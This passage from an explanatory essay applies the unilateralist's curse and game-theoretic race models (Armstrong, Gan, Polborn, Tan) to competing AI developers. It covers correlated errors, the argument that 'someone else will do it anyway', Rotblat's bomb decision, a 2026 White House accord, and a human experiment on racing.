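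Correlated errors also make agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose an outsider knows that an act is worth either +1 or −1 and hears all five developers call it good. If their errors are independent, this unanimous approval is about 4,200 times as likely if the act is good as if it is harmful. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 39 times as likely, and with identical errors about 5 times, the same as for one developer's approval. Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, which explains why a large group's average judgment tends to be right, and that theorem also requires uncorrelated errors. A regulator that treated five approvals based on the same tests as five separate checks would be badly overconfident.

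### When a rival's launch looks like evidence of safety

Developers also influence one another through their actions. A competent rival that releases a system presumably judged it safe, and a sensible observer should give that judgment some weight.

We can estimate how much one developer's decision affects another's by using the assumptions in one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples. Before seeing any evidence, each developer thinks the act's true value, V*, is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer's estimate of V* has an independent error of the same size. Suppose a second developer learns only that the first has gone ahead, and so that the first's estimate was above zero. By Bayes' rule, the second should now expect a positive value whenever its own estimate is above about −0.84. If V* = −1, the second developer's chance of going ahead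 rises from 16% to 44%.

The second developer has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a rival's mistake. A third developer that saw both launches and treated them as independent judgments would count the first judgment twice and become overconfident. Economists call a series of decisions like this an information cascade.

News of a refusal should have the opposite effect. If the second developer learned that the first had considered the same act and declined, it should require an estimate above +0.84, and would go ahead with the V* = −1 act only 3% of the time. But launches are public, while a company that decides against one often has no reason to announce it. Developers will therefore tend to see a larger share of the evidence for acting than of the evidence against it.

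A launch that causes no visible harm adds reassurance. This is justified for common and immediate dangers, but the launch is weak evidence about rare ones. If each launch had a 1% chance of causing disaster, about 99 out of 100 would still make the developer seem right.

### Where extra developers matter most

Publishing the weights of a dangerous model fits the premise best, because one developer can do it alone, nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and the number of developers able to build a model of any given strength grows every year. Even with a correlation of 0.5, increasing the number of developers from five to twenty raises P from 41% to 65% for an act with V* = −1.

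Competition is less likely to add developers capable of training the world's most capable AI system. Few can afford to try, and rising costs may keep it that way however intense the rivalry becomes. With so few developers, competition would have to worsen the unilateralist's curse mainly by changing how each of them decides.

When harm adds up across releases, as when every new product exposes more people to the same flaw, the total depends on how many developers go ahead. The expected number is the number of developers times each one's chance of going ahead, so correlation between their errors doesn't change it. Ten developers would on average produce twice as many mistaken releases as five, whether their errors were independent or identical. Imitation could push the number higher, because each mistaken release makes the next one more likely.

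Extra developers matter least when every developer's tests miss the same danger. In that case, merging five developers into one cautious laboratory would not help much if the laboratory kept using the same flawed test.

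## Why a rival removes the reason to hold back

The developers in the joint model act on their own estimates without asking why the others have held back. If well-meaning developers did ask, they would be more careful, and the curse would do much less damage. But this care is reliable only while nobody has anything to gain by acting, and even a small private gain can undo it.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

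Suppose several agents share a goal and any one of them can carry out some act. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, since otherwise the act happens anyway, so the agent should judge the act's value on the assumption that nobody else will do it. But in that case everyone else has considered the act and judged it bad, so an agent with a slightly favourable estimate is probably wrong.

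Bostrom and colleagues take this idea from auctions, where a sensible bidder bids less than its estimate to allow for the winner's curse. They work out how cautious agents should be if they cannot communicate. In their example, the act's true value, V*, varies as much as the agents' errors do. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above zero, but with two agents each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four only on one above 1. A lone agent with an estimate of exactly 1 would expect the act to be worth 0.5, because on average half of such an estimate is error. Knowing that three other agents' estimates were all below 1 lowers that expected value to about zero.

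The higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead with the V* = −1 act to 9%, from 49.9% if they act on any positive estimate. The chance that at least one goes ahead with an act worth +1 is still 94%. A lone agent does worse on both, going ahead with the harmful act 16% of the time and the beneficial one 84% of the time.

### Why acting on one's own judgment is unstable

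A simpler example shows the logic. Fifteen agents can each carry out an act that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each gets a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75% of the time. They all want the act to happen if it is good and not otherwise. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed this logic in 1998 for juries that must reach a unanimous verdict.

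Suppose every agent acts on a favourable signal. The choice of an agent that receives one then matters only if the other fourteen all received unfavourable signals. One of those cancels its own, which leaves thirteen. Each of the thirteen triples the odds that the act is bad, so the odds against it are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to 1. The agent should hold back, so rational agents would not all follow the rule of acting on a favourable signal.

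Never acting doesn't work either. If the others would stay out whatever they saw, their inaction carries no information. An agent who sees a favourable signal should then go ahead, because there is a 75% chance that the act is good.

The stable rule lies in between. Each agent acts on a favourable signal only some of the time, at random, and never on an unfavourable one. Let p be the accuracy of the signals, n the number of agents and a the chance of acting on a favourable signal. The rule is stable when the others' silence is just bad enough to cancel the agent's own good news:

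p/(1 − p) × [(1 − ap)/(1 − a(1 − p))]^(n − 1) = 1

With p = 0.75 and n = 15, a is about 15%. A bad act then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their signals. As more agents are added, the figure settles at about 42% instead of approaching certainty.

This is still a poor way to decide. The fifteen also miss 18% of good acts, so they are wrong about 30% of the time across good and bad acts. One agent deciding for all of them would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time.

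Armstrong (2012) proves more generally, in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, that if identical agents with identical preferences adopt the best strategy that all of them can share, none can improve the outcome by departing from it alone, so nobody has to enforce the restraint. He also shows that when such a strategy involves chance, an agent can change how often it acts without making the outcome worse. In the example, an agent with a favourable signal is indifferent between acting and waiting. That is harmless if it wants only the common good, but any private gain from acting will make it prefer to act.

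### What changes when there is something to win

The proof leaves out every case in which somebody else acts, because the agent's choice then makes no difference to the agent. This reasoning fails under competition because a developer that waits while a rival launches may lose customers, investors and staff, even when the harm will happen regardless.

The altered rule can be derived as an illustration. Let q be the chance that nobody else acts, and E the expected value of the act in the decisive case. The competitive gain g is the same whatever the rivals do. With probability q the developer's choice settles whether the act happens, and it gains g from acting in any case. It does better by going ahead when

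q × E + g > 0, which means E > −g/q

If g is zero, the threshold is zero for every value of q, so a rival makes no difference to a developer with nothing to win. If q is 1, the threshold is −g, as in the joint model, where developers took no account of one another. Otherwise, the threshold depends heavily on what the developer expects. With g = 0.1, it falls from −0.2 at q = 0.5 to −1 at q = 0.1, even though the prize is the same size and the developer cares just as much about the harm. The threshold falls because the developer now believes that holding back would rarely prevent anything.

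If rivals are quick to act, their holding back is strong evidence that the act is bad, but it happens so rarely that a small private gain can outweigh the risk. In the example with fifteen agents, suppose a good act is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and the other fourteen act on every favourable signal. An agent with a favourable signal is then decisive about once in 225 times. The act is almost certain to be bad in that case, but the expected loss from acting is only about 0.004, so a private gain of 0.005 outweighs it.

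### How restraint and haste sustain themselves

The size of q depends on what developers expect of one another. Suppose two developers both know that an act is worth −1, and each would gain 0.3 by going ahead. If one is sure its rival will wait, acting would leave it 0.7 worse off, so it waits too. If it is sure its rival will act, the harm will happen anyway, and acting leaves it 0.3 better off. Each developer switches from waiting to acting when its confidence that the other will wait drops below 30%. It is therefore stable for both to wait and also stable for both to act, although the danger is the same and both developers know it.

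The same rule explains why Tan's race model and Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reach different conclusions about whether a worse catastrophe deters developers. Tan says their model starts before the race, when both sides can still choose restraint and q can be close to 1. His own model assumes a rival is already rushing to deploy, which puts q near zero. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, he says a side that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

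Restraint is harder to sustain with fifteen agents. If each gains 0.05 by acting, they can still settle on a cautious rule under which each acts on about 21% of favourable signals, and a bad act goes ahead 56% of the time. But if each expects the others to act whatever their signals, each will do the same. At a gain of 0.07, or 7% of the harm, no cautious rule that all fifteen could share is stable, and everyone acts even on unfavourable signals.

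A developer's own actions can also change expectations. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so each side's racing lowers the other's q. Verification could raise q. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race between states to build superintelligence, argues that such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked in the past. It also argues that the assumptions that make a race look attractive imply that it would be extremely dangerous for the racers, so states that accept those assumptions should prefer cooperation.

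### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Developers often defend a risky step by saying that a competitor would take it if they did not. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, similarly cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

The argument works best for acts that do all their harm the first time. Once somebody has published a dangerous secret, publishing it again adds little harm. The argument fails if each release adds its own danger. Suppose two developers each release a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The combined chance is 9.75%, so the second release adds 4.75 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

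Let k be the share of the harm that a launch still adds when somebody else launches too. k is 0 for the published secret and 0.95 for the two releases. If E is the same whether or not others act, the threshold becomes −g/[q + (1 − q)k]. The table gives this threshold for g = 0.1.

| Chance that nobody else acts (q) | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.13 | −0.1 |
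| 0.1 | −1 | −0.18 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | −10 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

When k is 1, a rival gives a developer no additional excuse to launch. Even when k is 0.5, a developer that is almost certain somebody else will launch will accept only twice as much harm as it would without a rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game model of the race to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

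The value of k depends on the danger. It is low if two systems share a flaw that would cause disaster in either, because the second adds little risk. It is high if each new product gives more people the means to do harm. Even if a rival would launch anyway, it might not do so for another two years, and launching now loses time that could have gone to safety work.

### "Better us than a less careful rival"

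A developer can make the stronger claim that its own launch would be safer than the one it prevents. Tan calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium" and writes it as D × (π_self − π_rival), where D is the damage from a catastrophe and each π is that developer's chance of deploying a safe system. According to Tan, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to gain leverage over the industry's safety standards, and Sam Altman has presented American-led AI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman's argument is partly about who should hold power, a question that better estimates of the technical risk would not settle.

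This argument may be right, even though it makes the value of the act depend on who carries it out, which the original model of the curse rules out. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory and told that a more eager man will take it if he refuses. George would keep the other man out by accepting, because there is only one job, but a developer that launches first may not stop any rivals from launching.

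Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. If the careful developer launches and the rival then gives up, the risk falls from 10% to 5%. If both launch, and the risks are independent, it rises to 14.5%. Even if the rival were otherwise certain to launch, the careful developer's launch would reduce the risk only if it had at least a 47% chance of stopping the rival. If the rival had less than a 50% chance of launching anyway, the careful developer's launch would raise the risk even if it were certain to stop the rival.

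A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals is also subject to the curse. If five equally safe developers are each as likely to overrate their safety relative to the others as to underrate it, and their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one thinks it is safer than the rest. That developer will feel most obliged to go first. A developer that makes this argument therefore needs evidence about its rivals' safety that someone else has checked.

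### Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice. In Warsaw in early 1939, his experiments showed that splitting a uranium atom releases spare neutrons, and he realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on such weapons. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. In a 1985 essay quoted by The Independent, he wrote that "the thought that I would do it did not occur".

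In August Rotblat took his calculations to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Wertenstein found no mistakes and would not tell him what to do, but said he would not work on a bomb himself. Germany invaded Poland within days of Rotblat's return to England. According to the museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, by November his fear of a German bomb had outweighed his scruples, and he asked James Chadwick, who headed his laboratory in Liverpool, for permission to start work on one. He reasoned that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it.

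Rotblat had no prize to win and understood the danger, but his estimate of what Germany would do changed his mind. An Allied bomb might do good if Germany also built one and harm if Germany did not. If the potential good and harm were equal, working on the bomb made sense only if he thought a German bomb was more likely than not. That was a reasonable belief in 1939, but Germany dropped its effort long before the Allies had a bomb. In October 1944, at Los Alamos, Chadwick told him that intelligence now showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat left the project that December.

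Bostrom and colleagues use the case as a possible example of the curse, and write that Rotblat "unilaterally triggered" the British bomb project by confiding in colleagues. This probably overstates his part. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working on the same question in Birmingham without his knowledge, and in 1940 they concluded in a memorandum that a bomb was feasible. Britain would probably have gone ahead even if Rotblat had refused. He was wrong to expect that somebody in Germany would act, and his role in Britain was less decisive than he later believed.

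The project continued after its original reason disappeared. Rotblat recalled that most of the scientists who began the work had, like him, wanted a deterrent. Some stayed to see whether the calculations would prove right, and others came to think the bomb should be used to end the war with Japan. The museum describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds, although the CERN Courier cautions that the circumstances were complicated. Security officers, who had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, let him go on condition that he told nobody why. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so they did not learn of one of the few refusals that might have made them reconsider.

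### What competition does to the three cures

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for agents who can act alone and care about the common good. Each should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the curse would be expected to lift if everyone did the same. They suggest three ways to do this: sharing information, adjusting one's own estimate, and deferring to the group. Competition weakens all three to different degrees.

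A developer that warns its rivals of a danger may just be trying to slow them down. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that compete to be first to invest in a project that may have a hidden flaw. The paper notes that if nobody could check what firms said, every firm would claim to have found the flaw to discourage the others. Even with checkable evidence, a firm known to disclose less has an advantage, because it learns from its rivals' failures while they learn less from its own.

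Making everyone disclose may not help. When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, disclosure makes them learn faster but also invest sooner, and the two effects cancel out. If a project has an even chance of being good and costs 80% of the prize, Bobtcheff and colleagues' formula gives a 25% chance that some firm invests in it when it is bad, regardless of how many firms there are or how much they disclose. Disclosure can help once the runner-up also earns something, so the researchers advise governments to soften winner-take-all competition before promoting openness.

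*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models rivals who keep improving an invention before patenting it. As time passes, each grows more afraid of being beaten and settles for a less valuable result. If the rivals can see each other's progress, that fear makes them patent even sooner. This suggests that a safety report which also reveals how far ahead a developer is could speed up the race. It is not an argument against publishing safety findings, because the paper's main comparison does not involve a shared danger.

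Some evidence suggests that competitors do respond to credible bad news. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger of drug companies, which must report their trial results to regulators. When a company saw a rival abandon a project, it became more likely to drop its own if the two projects used similar technology, even though it had less reason to fear being beaten.

A bidder with more rivals must bid higher to win, but winning is also a stronger sign that it bid too much (Thaler, 1988). Firms in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model account for this second effect. If no rival has invested, they suspect that one has privately found a flaw, so they wait for more evidence. But they wait only until they expect investing to break even, while a planner acting for all of them would wait longer.

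AI developers may not show even this limited caution. In that model, a bad project costs only the firm that invests in it, so a firm can avoid the loss by waiting. An AI developer that waits is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by a rival, because the catastrophe would strike everyone.

Competitors can also take too much reassurance from seeing each other continue. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models a research race in which each firm treats a rival's staying in as a sign that the rival has good private evidence about the project. When one firm quits, the other learns that its rival's evidence was weaker than it had thought, and may quit at once and regret not having left earlier. The evidence in the model concerns whether the project will work, but AI developers could similarly become too confident that a project is safe because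 nobody else has stopped.

**Deferring to the group** is a cure that requires agents to accept a decision they disagree with, but not to change their minds. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which agreed on guidelines. Scientists compete for credit, so the pause shows that rivalry does not always prevent restraint. But it was short, and those who kept to it did not risk losing an entire market.

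If developers defer to national law, the decision can fall to the country that thinks best of a risky technology, since that country is the most likely to allow it. A vote among the developers can similarly fail if one of them ignores the result. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of five nations voting on a geoengineering project that one of them intends to carry out whatever the result. If one of five unbiased developers has a competitive gain of 0.5 and acts on its own estimate regardless of the vote, the chance that the V* = −1 act goes ahead rises from 3% to 32%. The other four may then decide that their restraint achieves little and stop deferring too.

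Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding such a nation from the vote may be fair and might encourage others to comply. But a developer that loses its vote can still launch. To remove the advantage of defecting, the others would need a limit that binds every competing developer at once.

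## How much risk competing developers accept in models and experiments

Even a small private gain can undo a developer's restraint, but that doesn't show how much risk competitors will accept. Economists and AI researchers have built models to calculate this, and two studies from the summer of 2026 had people and language models play out a race.

### Trading safety for speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

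When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε then faces two effects:

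- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI works, which has probability s, so the team gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = e = 1, the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each team knows these odds and would still do worse by being more careful on its own.

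Extra teams raise the risk because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness seldom harms it, yet it gains as much advantage by dropping a precaution as it would with two teams. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

### What developers know about their rivals

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions to stay in contention, while strong teams have room to be careful. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's level of precaution depends on its lead over the runner-up.

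If that lead is Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, so the probability of disaster is 90%.

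For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. With μ = e = 0.5, the corresponding risks are 50%, 78% and 67%, so the risk is highest when each team knows only its own capability.

Private knowledge also produces the only case in which adding teams makes the race safer. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. At these values, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to be the strongest of five than of two. If μ is 2, which makes corner-cutting matter more, the same change raises the risk from 19% to 44%.

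These results depend on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes instead that a lead only improves a state's chances of winning. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take more risks to win. Public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge does, unless small leads are highly decisive, in which case the second effect outweighs the first.

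Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because each side relies on the other to be careful.

For AI developers, the effect of openness therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth. If customers can easily switch to a better product a few months later, a developer that finds a rival close behind has less reason to take extra risks. This doesn't apply to information about the danger itself, since every team in these models already knows how dangerous its choices are.

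### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a month's delay must improve safety before a developer will accept it. Gan models the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. At racing speed they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three companies. Slower development lowers the risk because developers have more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability.

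Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the −ln(1 − P) scale used earlier for the joint model. A developer with a hurdle of 1% a month accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.01, which is about one percentage point of catastrophe probability when that probability is small. Developers with higher hurdles require a larger reduction for each month of delay, so they go faster.

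The hurdle is only 0.25% a month under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competing developer at once. No developer loses ground to the others, so the only cost of delay is that profits arrive later. Gan sets that cost at 3% a year.

If each developer instead chooses its own speed, but the commercial prize is awarded by lottery, a developer that speeds up endangers all three companies but counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the total. It still receives the whole benefit of earlier profits. The highest risk it will accept therefore triples to 0.75%.

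If arriving earlier also improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, each month saved is worth another 2.5% of its expected payoff, for a total gain of 2.75% a month. Because the developer counts only a third of the damage, it will speed up until the damage reaches three times that gain, or about 8.3% a month. Ignoring two-thirds of the hazard therefore triples the damage it will accept for any private gain from speed, including the gain from a better chance at the prize.

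| What each developer takes into account | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hazard, no prize for speed (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| A third of the hazard it adds, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| All the hazard it adds, prize for speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| A third of the hazard it adds, prize for speed | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |

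This resembles the compounding in the joint model, but both of Gan's factors are incentives. Nobody in the model misjudges the danger.

The inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then set the value of a head start to produce that share. The 8.3% is therefore what would explain such a fast race, not a measurement of how strongly real developers compete.

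The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, which depends on the assumed risk of full-speed development. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7%. Averaging over the order in which the two incentives are removed, Gan then attributes 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule to competition for the prize, down from 65%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no prize for speed can make half the computing power the developers' best choice.

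### One developer's restraint and a common rule

In Gan's model of three developers, one that slows down alone reduces the probability of catastrophe by only 27% as much as a rule for all three would. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls from 75% to 57%. The same limit on all three would bring it down to 6%.

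Most of that improvement comes from the developer no longer adding much danger of its own. The risk would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had kept going at full speed. Milder restraint by one developer does only slightly better relative to a common rule. If one developer goes down to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do, so one developer acting alone achieves 30% of the common rule's reduction.

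Rivals may not slow down at all. In Gan's model, a small cut leads them to slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of simply surviving, and to speed up if it is small. At the baseline values, their speed doesn't change. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about commitments in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, they find that when one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

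The commitment has to be convincing because, if all three of Gan's developers merely promised to go at the common pace, each would gain by breaking its promise.

Gan finds one other way to reach that pace. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would speed up the whole industry. Each would then weigh the full hazard its research adds. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model's only catastrophe is loss of control during development, so it leaves out the harm that others could do with published technology. Publication could slow the race and still increase the number of parties able to take a dangerous step alone.

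### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company is to set up internal safety controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

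Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up. It could lower the risk if audits led companies to do more safety work, but developers would use part of the extra safety to go faster. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racers would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

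If audits made safety research more productive instead, companies would race faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain. If the accord became law, the controls would be compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed.

This conclusion covers only the accord's effect on incentives. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, and a good outside auditor might help in a way the model cannot represent, by telling a developer that it has underestimated how dangerous its system is. In the joint model, that would reduce the estimate error d, and so weaken the unilateralist's curse, even if the competitive gain g stayed the same.

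### Racing at an expected loss

In Gan's model, developers slow down somewhat when the danger is greater, because each can reduce the risk by going slower. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. His formulas show how wide the range of bad decisions can become.

Suppose a system is 90% likely to be safe, costs 1 unit to deploy and would do 50 units of damage to each side if it failed. If the winner takes everything, a developer will deploy once the prize is worth about 1.1 units, but it needs a prize of at least 6.7 to break even after counting its own expected share of the damage. For any prize between 1.1 and 6.7, it deploys even though it expects to lose. Doubling the damage raises the break-even prize to 12.2 but doesn't change the prize at which the developer deploys.

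Sharing the prize would close this gap only if the runner-up received about 45% of it in the first case and 48% in the second.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving artificial general intelligence has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

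More resources always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the same cutoff. They reduce the risk when the technology arrives in a market below the critical size and increase it in a market above that size. Limiting every firm's access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few competitors. UChicago Harris adds that firms may want regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that also binds their rivals lets them spend more on safety without falling behind.

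### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

Formal models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Polborn, one of those colleagues, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion working alone.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the developer's chance of winning the prize. But if the loosest developer passes some unknown critical level, a catastrophe strikes everyone. All the developers end up as loose as the one that wants the prize most, because a developer with stricter limits than its rivals gives up part of its chance of winning without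 making anyone safer.

A single developer would take no risk in this model, and risk is highest with two. Each additional rival makes a small advantage less likely to win the prize, while a catastrophe remains just as bad for the developer that causes it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, additional rivals increase risk because a losing team's carelessness does no harm.

The table compares the three models with available figures. The first column uses Armstrong and colleagues' model with μ = e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, and the second uses Gan's baseline. The third uses Polborn's model with a prize worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a 1% advantage in strength raises a developer's odds of winning by about 35%.

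| Competitors | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Each developer adds to a shared hazard | The most reckless developer sets the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 39% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 38% |

Polborn's own formula gives a risk of 32% for five competitors, but it covers only very small changes in restrictions. At 32%, one of the five could gain by going about 6% further than the rest. The last column therefore shows the lowest risk at which no competitor gains from a change of any size. This risk still falls slightly as more competitors join.

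In Gan's model, the danger at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, so adding developers raises the risk only because they race harder. Four developers race at the maximum possible speed. If each additional developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one developer to five.

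The disagreement matters for the compounding argument because the joint model kept the competitive gain g constant while adding developers. If Gan is right, g should rise with their number, and the problems compound more strongly than the earlier figures suggested. If Polborn is right, g should fall. Whether that would cancel the effect of the extra developers depends on the act:

- **For an act with V\* = −1**, two developers with g = 0.5 go ahead 52% of the time. Five with no competitive gain at all go ahead 58% of the time, so no fall in g to zero or above can make up for the greater number.
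- **For an act with V\* = −3**, two developers with g = 2 go ahead 29% of the time. Five do so equally often if g falls to 1.5.

For plainly harmful acts, then, a moderate fall in competitive pressure could offset three extra decision makers.

### How people play a race

In the models, competitors calculate their best moves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one rival.

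In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, or the players split them if they were level.

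Playing Unsafe put only the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all earnings, depending on the group, and one who had played Unsafe half the time had half that chance.

The stated risk had little effect on participants' choices. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

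The prize may partly explain why players were indifferent to the stated risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. A player who switches to Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that single choice carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, and it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 units. A selfish player therefore had good reason to take some risk in every group, which makes the indifference less irrational than it looks.

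The other player's last choice mattered more. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe more than doubled if the other player had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the earlier argument that developers who expect others to act will stop holding back.

The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a participant trailed. That result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the participant's first move. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations do not establish causation.

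In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not always gamble. If the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable, it waits until it catches up before using a risky technology.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much risk competition added. And an Unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas the curse and the AI race both involve deciding whether to endanger others.

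### How language models play it

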